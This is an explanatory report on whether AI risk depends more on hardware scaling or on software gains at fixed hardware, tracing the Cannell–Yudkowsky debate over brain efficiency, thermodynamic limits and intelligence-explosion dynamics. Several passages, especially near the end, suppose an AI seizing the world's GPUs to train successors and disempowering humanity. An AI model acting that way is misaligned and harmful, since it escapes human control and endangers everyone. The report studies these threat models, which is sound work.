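# Does AI risk depend more on how far larger systems outstrip smaller ones, or on how intelligent a system can become on fixed hardware?

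## What exactly is being compared?

An AI system can become more intelligent by running on more hardware, or by running better software on the hardware it already has. People who argue about AI risk have long disagreed over which matters more. In April 2023, Jacob Cannell, an engineer whose business rents out graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), posted *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* on the web forum LessWrong. He attacked a scenario he attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that AI will probably wipe out humanity. In the scenario, an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, becomes vastly smarter within days or hours, and kills everyone. Cannell objected that the human brain is already efficient, which leaves little room for a sudden leap on the AI's existing hardware. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that a superintelligence could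 simply make itself a brain "the size of a factory".

The two men were not quite contradicting each other. Let a system's intelligence be I = f(H, S), where H stands for hardware and S for software. (Neither of them uses this notation, but it helps to distinguish claims like theirs.) The scaling comparison holds S constant and varies H. A scaled-up system has more chips or more running time, and usually more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned), but the basic recipe stays the same. The fixed-hardware comparison is about how far S can improve while H is held constant, at some set stock of chips, memory and power.

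Habryka's reply is about how far larger systems outstrip smaller ones, while Cannell's argument is mostly about how intelligent a system can become on fixed hardware. When a commenter suggested that Cannell was ruling out only a sudden, roughly millionfold gain on the hardware the AI already had, Cannell largely agreed. In the same thread, he called it obvious that AIs would end up much smarter than people, mainly by running faster on much more power.

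Cannell's follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) ("foom" is forum slang for a sudden leap in machine intelligence), presents his own, more detailed scheme. It multiplies intelligence per arithmetic operation by operations per unit of energy and by the energy available. A second product uses money in place of energy, and the smaller of the two products sets the limit. Intelligence per operation is S. H combines the other two factors, which distinguish having better chips from having more of them.

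### A hundredfold gain, worked through

Compute, the usual measure of hardware at work, is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) the hardware performs. Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used each time someone runs the finished model. Cannell estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took around 10^25 FLOP. He put the gap between his home machine and the world's largest supercomputers at not quite four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A cluster performs twice as many operations in two months as in one, so a fair fixed-hardware comparison must also hold running time constant.

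Software efficiency is how much capability a system gets from each unit of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year and the software efficiency of training about threefold, so effective training compute was growing about 13.5-fold a year.

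Improving one machine's software a hundredfold gives it an effective compute of 1 × 100 = 100. Leaving the software unchanged and buying 99 more machines gives the same total, 100 × 1 = 100, so the two systems are equal by this measure.

They are equal only if the gain holds at every scale, and there is good reason to doubt that it generally does. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain from a new algorithm as a function of compute, g(C), such that the new algorithm with compute C/g(C) matches the old one with compute C. The example above assumes that g is always 100. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs, an older design for handling text, and small Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error. At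 a harder target, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Adding other innovations and extending the trend, they estimate a total gain since 2012 of perhaps 20-fold for a training run of 10^16 FLOP, and about 3,360-fold for a run of the size that leading developers could carry out in 2023. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest network had 29 million parameters, but the gain also grew with compute in the experiments themselves.

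So a laboratory that measures a hundredfold gain from software on its biggest cluster may find a much smaller gain when it runs the same software on one small machine. H and S are not independent. How far software can go on fixed hardware differs between a laptop and a data centre, so anyone who quotes a rate of software progress should say at what scale it holds.

The example also depends on an assumption about how the hundred machines are used. They could pool their compute to train one better model, or they could run a hundred copies of the old one. A hundredfold gain in inference efficiency provides the copies. In the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so enough copies could substitute for a better model. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led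 the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and distinguishes efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a model of the standard kind and raises the same worry about it. The model sets the amount of AI labour equal to compute times efficiency, and the paper acknowledges that this describes growth in labour rather than in the intelligence of any one system. The paper treats its result as something like a lower bound, because developers could also spend effort on making the AI smarter.

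### A level or a lead

People often confuse this first distinction with a second one, between absolute and relative intelligence. Absolute intelligence is how well a system can perform tasks in the world, regardless of what other systems can do. Relative intelligence is how capable it is compared with another system, or with everyone who might oppose it, and the difference between the two sides is the capability gap. If every computer in a chess tournament became twice as fast, they would all play better and their standings should stay about the same, but a human who entered would do worse than before.

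A system can have a large lead over others but little absolute capability, or the reverse. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, was well ahead of most programs that wrote text, but it was not capable enough to threaten a government. If every laboratory in the world had a system that could design a deadly virus, all of those systems would be dangerous even though none had a lead. Combining this distinction with the one between hardware and software gives four different worries.

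| | Absolute intelligence: what the system can do | Relative intelligence: how far ahead it is |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up (more H, same S) | Somebody builds a cluster large enough to train a model that can design a working bioweapon. Rivals with equal clusters may be able to do the same. | One company or state owns most of the chips, and its system outclasses all others although everyone uses the same methods. |
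| Fixed hardware (same H, better S) | Software improves until an ordinary computer can train a model that used to need a data centre. | One laboratory finds better methods, keeps them secret, and pulls away from rivals who own just as many chips. |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes an extreme case of the lower left cell, in which a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. That would be a disaster even if nobody were ahead of anybody else. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss the lower right cell, among other concerns, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They point out that the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another work only while no party can vastly out-think the rest, and that a state might turn a modest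 military lead into a decisive one.

This report's question compares the upper right cell (how far larger systems outstrip smaller ones) with the lower left (how intelligent a system can become on fixed hardware). Someone who chooses the lower left may mean that software matters more than hardware, or that levels matter more than leads, and these are separate opinions. One commenter on Cannell's post held only the opinion about levels. He wrote that absolute levels of intelligence worried him far more than intelligence per watt, citing nuclear bombs, which are dangerous without being efficient.

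### Why the route matters when the result is the same

Suppose two developers reach the same effective compute, one by adding hardware and the other by improving algorithms. Their systems may perform alike, but the developers got there on different schedules and left different evidence of their work.

Chan and colleagues observe that improved AI systems can be used in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Cannell put the lead time at months or years even for existing types of chip. A software change to the code around a finished model can take effect within days, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that more efficient inference cuts running costs at once. But a better training method has to wait for the next training run, and long runs can last three months or more, though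 that is still less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

Software also spreads by copying. A method that took a team two years to find may fit in a short file, and the next user can get it for almost nothing. Chips are easy to count because factories make them one by one, but there is no comparable way to count algorithms. In 2023 Cannell estimated from Nvidia's output alone that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs. That figure is long out of date, but anyone with sales data can still make the same kind of estimate, and large data centres are hard to hide from satellites.

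Because of these differences in speed, the route comes up in arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. Most accounts of a fast takeoff attribute it to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover nearly all technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

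The feedback loop can run through hardware or software. AI can help design better chips, but each round then has to wait for factories to make them. If the loop runs through software alone and accelerates by itself while the stock of hardware stays constant, the result is a software-driven intelligence explosion. The definition requires acceleration because a loop can exist and still slow down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues stress that even fully automating AI research would not guarantee acceleration. They also reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case in which capability becomes infinite in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress happen within months.

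### Intelligence has no agreed unit

All of these comparisons are about more and less intelligence, and some are about how many times more. When Cannell describes Yudkowsky's AI as improving by "many" orders of magnitude, he means its efficiency, the intelligence it gets per dollar or per joule, which leaves the unit of intelligence unspecified. His follow-up proposes measuring intelligence in bits, as the mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the future states of the world. This is roughly how much the agent's choices now determine what happens later. Calculating it for an agent at large in the world, however, would require a model of everything the agent might bring about. Tadepalli doesn't use a unit. The "technology level" in the model has "no natural units", so the data can determine only ratios between growth rates.

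*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that the metre became a unit by agreement, as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, but people do not agree that intelligence is a single thing to measure. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) use the term "realists" for those who think intelligence is a single capacity that a good enough test could measure in any system. Pluralists see many capacities, each tied to its context, with no common measure. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) adds that psychology and neuroscience have not settled on a definition either, so AI researchers who treat benchmark scores as a proxy for intelligence are relying on an unsettled concept.

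The statistics somewhat favour the realists. If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single number can summarise most of the results. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores among leading models. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) offers second-hand evidence on the other side. It reports an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, in which the common factor accounted for as much as 92% of the variation up to early 2024, then fell to about 64% as models specialised for reasoning appeared. Those models gained on tests of reasoning and lost on tests of execution. The 79.4% and 64% figures come from different models and tests, so comparing them is not very informative. A sample that mixes old, weak models with new, strong ones will also tend to show a large common factor, because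 the new ones beat the old at nearly everything. Even a perfect common factor would only rank the models, and could not show that one was twice as intelligent as another.

*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that it is not, but that this damages the argument about risk less than one might expect. Animal intelligence is no simple quantity either, and humans still outclass chimpanzees. This seems right for claims that one system could outmanoeuvre another, which only require ranking the systems on the tasks that matter. Claims about how fast the gap is growing require a unit of measurement, and people use stand-ins for it.

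Effective compute is one of these, and it measures what goes into a system. A common measure of output is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. According to METR figures cited by Tadepalli, the horizon has doubled every four to seven months on a suite of software and research tasks. Time horizons can be compared as multiples, but going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks does not make a model twice as good at persuasion or biology.

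## Does the human brain show how much intelligence fixed hardware can hold?

Intelligence may have no agreed unit, but the human brain is a useful reference point because its abilities are familiar. It runs on about 10 watts by Cannell's figure, roughly the power of an LED bulb. If physics allows nothing much better, an AI that matches people watt for watt has little room to improve its hardware. But a far better mind might run on the same power if the brain falls well short of what physics allows.

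Yudkowsky holds that the brain is an inefficient computer. In a passage from late 2021, which Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he estimated that its computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. He attributed this to the way neurons send signals. Each electrical pulse lets charged atoms (ions) through the neuron's membrane, and the cell must then pump thousands of them back along every stretch of its length. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it has been evolving for over 1.5 billion years. General intelligence is much younger than even neurons, so Yudkowsky expected the brain's software to reach less than 1% of the theoretical maximum. He concluded that it must be possible to build a general intelligence that needs far less computation than a brain.

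This combines a claim about hardware with a claim about software. Later debate has mostly been about the hardware claim, probably because it includes numbers.

### The energy of one synaptic operation

Cannell had worked out his case in an earlier post, *Brain Efficiency*. The brain keeps what it has learned in its synapses, the junctions between neurons. Cannell counts about 2 × 10^14 of them, each active about once every two seconds, which comes to 10^14 operations a second. He treats each operation as roughly one multiplication, of the incoming signal by the strength of the synapse. Dividing the power by the rate gives the energy of one operation:

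10 W ÷ 10^14 per second = 10^-13 J ≈ 600,000 eV

An electronvolt (eV) is the energy one electron gains in crossing one volt. Dividing 600,000 eV by half a million gives about 1.2 eV, and dividing it by a million gives about 0.6 eV. Cannell rounds this to 1 eV and argues that no conventional computer could do the work of a synapse with so little energy.

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the relevant limit, now named after him, in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature that is about 0.02 eV, so 0.6 eV would allow about thirty erasures, which seems like plenty for multiplying two small numbers.

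Cannell argues that a bit held in place by only 0.02 eV is useless because heat flips it about half the time. By his figures, a bit held by 0.1 eV still fails about 1% of the time, and errors become rare enough for a modern chip only at around 1 eV.

His second reason is that a synapse is an analogue device. It represents a quantity by how many ions cross the membrane. A count of N ions fluctuates at random by roughly √N, so the synapse can represent only about √N distinct levels. To match the precision of an 8-bit number, which has 256 levels, it needs around 65,000 ions, and Cannell's own formula gives about 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, 100,000 ions use at least 10,000 eV per operation. For the whole brain, Cannell puts this minimum at 0.1 to 1 W, and he adds a similar amount for the wiring. The brain uses 10 W, so by his reckoning it uses perhaps 5 to 50 times this combined minimum.

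The 8-bit figure matters a great deal because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of ions needed. Cannell cites measurements from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, that average about 5 bits. A 5-bit synapse would need 1/64 as many ions as an 8-bit one. He acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the few precise ones need so many ions that they dominate the average.

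The count of operations is uncertain too. *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Joe Carlsmith's review of the estimates for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, warns that neuroscientists know too little about how the brain processes information for any such figure to be robust. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as Cannell thinks, each one uses a tenth as much energy and the brain looks ten times as efficient. A commenter on the later prize contest pointed out that Carlsmith was estimating the computation required to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to reproduce what it does. This may be much more than the useful computation the brain performs, just as simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom takes far more arithmetic than the calculator does.

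### Which limit?

The best-known reply is *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, which the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil posted in April 2023. DaemonicSigil mainly argues that Landauer's limit concerns the energy lost when a bit is erased, which can be much smaller than the energy that holds the bit in place. In principle, a computer can recover much of the holding energy, as an electric car does with its energy of motion when it brakes. So a reliable bit may need 1 eV to hold it, fifty times the Landauer limit, but the computer doesn't have to lose all of that energy when it erases the bit.

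DaemonicSigil also denied that multiplication has to be analogue. A digital device that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then erases both must lose at least 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. The brain's 600,000 eV is about two million times that minimum, which is more than Yudkowsky's figure of half a million.

| | Energy per operation |
|---|---|
| What the brain spends (10 W, 10^14 operations a second) | about 600,000 eV |
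| Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit analogue synapse | about 10,000 eV |
| Half a million times less than the brain spends | about 1.2 eV |
| Six orders of magnitude less than the brain spends | about 0.6 eV |
| DaemonicSigil's minimum for an 8-bit digital multiplication | 0.32 eV |
| Landauer limit for erasing a single bit | about 0.02 eV |

But the 0.32 eV figure covers only the sixteen input bits. An ordinary multiplying circuit also discards many intermediate results, and erasing each one uses energy. To reach 0.32 eV, the device would have to keep the intermediate results and run its steps backwards to clear them, which is called reversible computing. Cannell replied that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, the only kind people know how to build. He said that almost nobody was working on reversible ones. When another commenter objected that "thermodynamic limits" was a misleading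 name, he agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

Physicists had made both points years before. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) records that Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near Landauer's limit, noting that cells sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. But in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert reported that statistical physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter. He also presumed that the brain is highly optimised for energy because it uses so much. These opinions are compatible, because the brain can use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires and still be close to the best that anyone could build out of cells.

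Whether this helps Yudkowsky depends on which limit he had in mind. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that Yudkowsky meant conventional computers, because it would be odd to complain about pumping ions if the comparison was with an exotic superconducting machine, and because he never mentions reversible computing. If Yudkowsky meant the ultimate limit, his number is reasonable, but an AI running on today's chips can't make use of it. One of DaemonicSigil's readers told Cannell that Yudkowsky doesn't believe a program can improve the thermodynamic efficiency of its hardware by rewriting its own code.

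Cannell compared himself to a physicist who calculates that the next nuclear test won't set fire to the atmosphere, and who doesn't have to prove that no future technology could. That is a fair defence against a scenario that takes days, but a weaker answer to the broader question of how much intelligence fixed hardware could hold, because that hardware might be of a kind nobody has built yet.

### Wires, and a prize for checking them

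Cannell's estimate of the energy used by wiring turned out to be the weakest part of his physics. He pictured a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that each use energy to pass a bit to the next. From this he derived a minimum of about 10 to 100 femtojoules to move one bit one millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 J). This is close to what real chips use, and he counted the agreement as strong evidence for his model. DaemonicSigil objected that moving a bit needn't use any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

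In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He admired Cannell's ideas and had given a talk on them, but said he couldn't assess the analysis himself. The post attracted more than a hundred comments. That July, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he named Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil, Steven Byrnes and a commenter called spxtr as the winners. Each received $150, and Cannell paid part of the prize money.

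Erdil had suggested looking for an ordinary cable that lost less energy than Cannell's minimum, and spxtr found one. A hundred metres of a commercial coaxial cable, fed with 1 W of signal, could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second and would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. That is 1/200 of the lowest figure in Cannell's range. Byrnes disputed the division of a wire into tiles. He argued that on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises everywhere at practically the same time, so neighbouring stretches never hold different bits, and no bits are copied from tile to tile or erased.

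An exchange under the original *Brain Efficiency* post may explain why the tile model fits real chips so well. A commenter estimated from textbook formulas that the wires on a chip have a capacitance (the charge they store for each volt) of about 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre. Cannell's tiles gave the same value, and he thought this was almost certainly not a coincidence. But charging such a wire to one volt takes ½CV², or about 65 femtojoules per millimetre, which is in the middle of his range. Ordinary chips use this much energy because they charge the wire and then throw the charge away. At a tenth of the voltage, they would use a hundredth as much. The way engineers design chips can therefore explain the agreement without any law that forbids better ones, and spxtr drew the same conclusion from the cable.

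Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he had become "much more skeptical" and that the tile model was probably invalid, though he still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible. He was a layman judging whether arguments were new and substantive, so the prizes don't establish who was right about the physics. Anyone can check the coaxial cable example, which shows that Cannell's minimum is not a law of nature. But a coaxial cable would be useless inside a skull, and the brain's wiring may still be about as good as living tissue allows.

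### Slow, with plenty of memory

The argument that the brain trades speed for memory holds up better against the criticism. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times. Cannell thinks the brain is slow to save energy. Power rises in proportion to speed, so a brain-like machine that used 10 W at the brain's speed would need 10 kW to run a thousand times faster, and 10 MW to run at a chip's speed. Within 10 W, a designer can have a fast machine with a small memory or a slow one with a huge memory. Cannell argues that the slow one is better for learning, since a mind has to store a great deal of what it experiences. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits in a lifetime, after compression, and that the synapses hold about as many. People forget most of what they see, so it's hard to know how strongly this match supports his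 argument.

GPUs are designed the opposite way. Cannell estimates that a single 2021 GPU could perform about as many operations per second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network. The connection strengths are also stored in separate memory chips, so the GPU must fetch them every time it uses them. The brain avoids this fetching because each synapse stores its strength where it does the multiplication. Cannell proposes linking about a thousand GPUs, which together hold one network and can run about a thousand copies of it at once. Each fetch then serves all the copies, and each copy uses 1 kW or less.

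All of this assumes that a good mind works roughly the way the brain does, performing huge numbers of simple steps at once but few in a row. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another in a second, while a neuron can perform about a hundred, and he thinks some tasks take vastly less computation when done in sequence. Cannell answers that a chip doing one thing at a time leaves nearly all of its circuits idle, and that the AI systems that work are highly parallel.

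A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* gave a small example in Yudkowsky's favour. A programmer who had to calculate a sine in two clock ticks would need to store a giant table of answers, but with two hundred ticks could use a short formula that needs almost no memory. Evolution could not have produced the second method for any task that an animal must complete in a fraction of a second. The commenter suggested that an AI might combine a big parallel processor with a small, fast, serial one. Nobody has shown that general intelligence has shortcuts of this sort, but if it does, we shouldn't expect to find them in the brain.

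The same limitation affects Cannell's argument from evolution. He points out that natural selection has tested neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years, that primates, whales and elephants, all long-lived, evolved very large brains separately, and that AI researchers also arrived at neural networks. He thinks a radically better design is unlikely to have gone undiscovered after so much searching. But evolved brains had to grow from cells, run on food and fit through a birth canal. One of his commenters made a similar point about flight, noting that birds travel very far per calorie but a jet crosses the Atlantic faster.

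### Efficient hardware can run poor algorithms

Even if Cannell is right about all the hardware, a brain near the limit for conventional computers could still be running bad software, just as a perfectly built laptop can run a badly written program. *Brain Efficiency* sets software aside at the start, and excludes the methods people use to discover theories of physics or design better AI. Those are the abilities that matter most in an argument about self-improving machines.

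Cannell also concedes that the case for the brain being inefficient is strong for some modern tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. By his figures, someone who takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head uses about 6 × 10^15 synaptic operations. The schoolbook method requires only sixteen single-digit multiplications and some addition, so nearly all of those operations contribute nothing to the answer, however efficient each one is.

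Cannell would answer that people began doing long multiplication too recently for the brain to have evolved for it, and that the brain is good at what it did evolve to do. His best example is vision. People recognise objects in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for perhaps a dozen steps from one group of neurons to the next. It's hard to see how any circuit of slow parts could do it in many fewer. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop features in their first layers that resemble those in the brain's visual cortex. This is good evidence about vision, but to extend it to the rest of thought, Cannell relies on the view that the cortex is one general learning system, which learns to see simply because the eyes are connected to it.

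His evidence on learning speed is weaker. *Brain Efficiency* credits AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with reaching champion level at Go after about 40,000 games, about as many as a professional plays in ten years. But the figures he gives for this are 100,000 updates of 4,000 board positions each, or 400 million positions. At the hundred or so positions per game that he uses elsewhere, that is about four million games, a hundred times his estimate. In his 2023 follow-up he says that AlphaZero trained on far more games than any expert could play in a lifetime. With this correction, the brain looks better at learning than AlphaZero, but that doesn't show it is near the best possible, because both could be far from it. A commenter had raised this concern about comparing brains with today's AI.

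The follow-up also argues from video games. Each new generation of consoles had new limits, and within a few years programmers were getting about as much out of the machines as anyone ever would. No engineer, however clever, will run Unreal Engine 5, a modern graphics system, on an Atari 2600 from the 1970s. So fixed hardware has a ceiling, and skilled people can get near it quickly. But thousands of programmers were trying new tricks on the Atari, and they could test one in an afternoon and see at once whether it worked, whereas no one has ever tuned the learning rules of a human brain this way.

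Cannell called his software argument "softer and less quantitative". When one of DaemonicSigil's readers objected that it was far weaker than his hardware argument, Cannell defended it by citing his record of predictions, in particular that scaling up neural networks would work. That record deserves some credit, but the success of scaling shows that a simple method improves with more compute, not how much better another method might do with the same amount.

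### Different people, nearly the same brain

Humans provide a rough test because their abilities vary widely on similar hardware. The essay *Scaling laws vs individual differences* contrasts this variation with the scaling of neural networks. As researchers enlarge a network, its prediction error L usually falls as a power law, L = aN^-b, where N is the number of parameters and b is small. If b were 0.1, doubling the network's size would reduce its error by only about 7%. Human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two, so scaling laws alone would predict that people are all about equally intelligent. But some people transform mathematics while others struggle with simple arithmetic.

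The essay considers four explanations for the differences between people. First, the differences may be real but tiny in terms of error, with many valuable tasks clustered near the human level, so that a slight improvement makes many of them possible. Second, the differences may only look large because people study the tasks on which humans differ and ignore the thousands that nearly everyone can do. Third, harmful mutations may degrade each brain by a different amount, perhaps by making its signals noisier. Fourth, some people's brains may have a better architecture that gets more out of every neuron. The author favours a mixture of the first and third explanations and, to a lesser extent, the second.

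If the mutation theory is right and every human brain is a damaged copy of a better design, an undamaged brain would outperform everyone who has ever lived, on the same 10 W. But much of that gain would come from repairing hardware. An AI that ran the brain's algorithms on reliable chips, which wouldn't carry the mutations, might have this advantage from the start. Replies to the essay complicate the test further. One commenter compared human brains to networks trained on GPUs that make small multiplication errors, different on each GPU. Another thought that motivation matters as much as anything, since a child who does mathematics for fun will get far more practice than one who doesn't.

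A reader of *Brain Efficiency* had raised a similar objection by citing John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, whose brain presumably used no more energy than anyone else's. Cannell denied that von Neumann showed a brain could be orders of magnitude more productive. Cannell may well be right about the size of the gap, since nobody has a unit for measuring it. But von Neumann does show that brain-like hardware can hold much more intelligence than the typical brain has, and since he was a product of chance, there is no reason to think he reached the limit.

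If clever people used less energy to think, that would be stronger evidence. Richard Haier and colleagues proposed something like this in 1988, after measuring how much glucose people's brains consumed during a reasoning test. *Intelligence and neural efficiency* (2009), a review of the research since, found that most early studies supported their proposal but that later ones were contradictory. The results also varied with sex and with the type and difficulty of the task.

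### A brain in a basement

Byrnes, one of the prize winners, makes the boldest recent argument from the brain in his 2025 post *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*. He doubts that large language models will lead to superintelligence, and expects it to come instead from a different kind of AI, built around a fairly simple learning algorithm like the one he believes runs in the human cortex. He argues that such an algorithm must exist, and that the human brain can run it, because humans invented language, science and industry without a more advanced civilisation's writings to learn from. Once researchers find the algorithm, he thinks they may need very little further work to turn it from a curiosity into a superintelligence, which a small group could run on modest hardware.

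This argument doesn't require the brain to be inefficient, and Cannell's figures support part of it. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that anyone who knew what remains unknown about the brain could already train a brain-sized model on about a thousand GPUs, in a month or so, for about $1 million. Cannell and Byrnes agree that the missing ingredient is knowledge. But Cannell thinks the brain's algorithm is already near the best available, while Byrnes expects machines to go far beyond people soon after they have that algorithm.

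One reader of Byrnes's post objected that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found a core algorithm, if there is one. Another answered that the compute of a human lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, now costs only about $200,000, so many more people can afford to experiment with rival designs. A third objected that a GPU follows connections through a large, sparse network far more slowly than a brain does, and that a better design may show its advantage only above a certain size. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give the claim about size some support, since the Transformer's advantage over the older design grew with compute.

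Running such a mind in a basement is also more plausible than training one there. In 2023 Cannell put the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes and a high-end GPU's at 100 gigabytes, so a hundred GPUs could hold the whole network, and fewer would be enough if much of the brain's memory is irrelevant to reasoning. But he also estimated that training a human-level system would take between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. Ten GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second continuously, would need about three years for the lower figure and three centuries for the upper one. To finish training in a few months with that hardware, a small group would need an algorithm that learns at least ten times as efficiently as Cannell's most favourable estimate for the brain.

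## Can a larger machine make up for a limit on efficiency?

A small group with ten GPUs would struggle to train a human-level mind in a reasonable time, but a large company can use far more. Oliver Habryka made a similar point with the example of a factory-sized brain in his reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He argued that even if Jacob Cannell was right about the brain's efficiency, a bigger machine would be enough to defeat humanity. Habryka thought that AI could gain 10 to 30 orders of magnitude without packing more computation into the same space, and that the output of a single power plant would probably be enough to disempower humanity.

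As a claim about power, that range is much too high. A typical large power plant produces about 1 GW (a billion watts), eight orders of magnitude more than the brain's 10 W. Ten orders of magnitude would take a hundred such plants, and thirty would take the output of about 25,000 Suns. His point doesn't depend on the exaggeration, though, because eight orders of magnitude is still a lot.

A second commenter, apparently the user DirectedEvolution, expanded the objection. Cannell had concluded that a superintelligence couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain "running on equivalent hardware". The commenter accepted his analysis of speed and memory, but pointed out that the conclusion holds only if the hardware is equivalent. Anyone with enough money can enlarge a data centre, whereas a brain has to fit in a skull. The commenter therefore asked why an AI couldn't get past any limit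 on efficiency by using more material and energy, and why energy per operation should matter more than, for example, the number of brain-sized intelligences the world can produce in a year.

Cannell said he didn't need to answer the first question, because he agreed that brute force can overcome limits on efficiency to some extent. He also agreed that energy doesn't tightly limit early human-level AI. He thought it would limit a superintelligence, since a mind that can overpower humanity must, almost by definition, have more intelligence than humanity, and needs correspondingly more compute and energy.

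### How many minds can one power plant run?

Cannell had remarked that a 1 GW power plant could support 100 million minds at 10 W each. Habryka asked why efficiency matters if one plant can run that many brains. Cannell replied that he was talking about the distant future, when chips might be as efficient as brains. Elsewhere he assumed that an early human-level AI on GPUs would use about 20 kW, and at that rate the plant could run only 50,000. All of the world's electricity, which he put at under 5 TW (5,000 GW), could run at most 250 million, about one for every thirty people alive.

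Cannell thought that chips would run out long before power did. He estimated that 1 GW could run about a million GPUs, in a data centre that would cost over $100 billion. He put Nvidia's output of high-end GPUs at under 100,000 a year, but within days raised this to a few hundred thousand. He doubted that 100,000 copies of a model a generation beyond GPT-4 could easily disempower humanity, even if somebody built the data centre and ran them.

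Another of his readers thought far fewer would be enough, since the conquistadors, and later Hitler and Stalin, each took over a noticeable share of humanity with one brain. But those men had armies and allies, and Hitler and Stalin each had a state, so a better comparison would count everyone who worked for them. A large number of AI copies might be more like such an organisation than like one dictator.

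Habryka answered that the bottleneck was therefore chip production, which would probably ease over the next few decades. By the end, Cannell agreed that the main crux was "the amount of slack in software and scaling laws", provided that an AI had no easy way to build vastly better computers with nanotechnology. Energy was hardly part of the argument by then, and the remaining questions were how quickly an AI could get more chips and how much it would gain from them.

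### A bigger training run for every level

Cannell tried to put limits on the speed in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He set software improvement aside and asked how fast an AI could climb if it somehow took over all of the world's high-end GPUs, which he rounded up to a million. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would perform this many in a day:

10^6 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

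He combined this with his range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for training a human-level system, and assumed that each further level of capability takes ten times more than the last. The "level" is a loose unit, and he noted that successive GPT models seemed to be a hundredfold apart. With the factor of ten, the million GPUs would need these times:

| System to be trained | If human level takes 10^24 FLOP | If human level takes 10^26 FLOP |
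|---|---|---|
| Human level | 15 minutes | 1 day |
| One level above | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Two levels above | 1 day | 100 days |
| Three levels above | 10 days | nearly 3 years |

Cannell concluded that an AI could perhaps climb three levels in a week if each level needs relatively little compute, and not quite one if each needs much more. The figure of three is slightly too high, because a week's compute is enough for two levels and only about half of the third. In either case, a cluster ten times larger gains only one more level in the same time.

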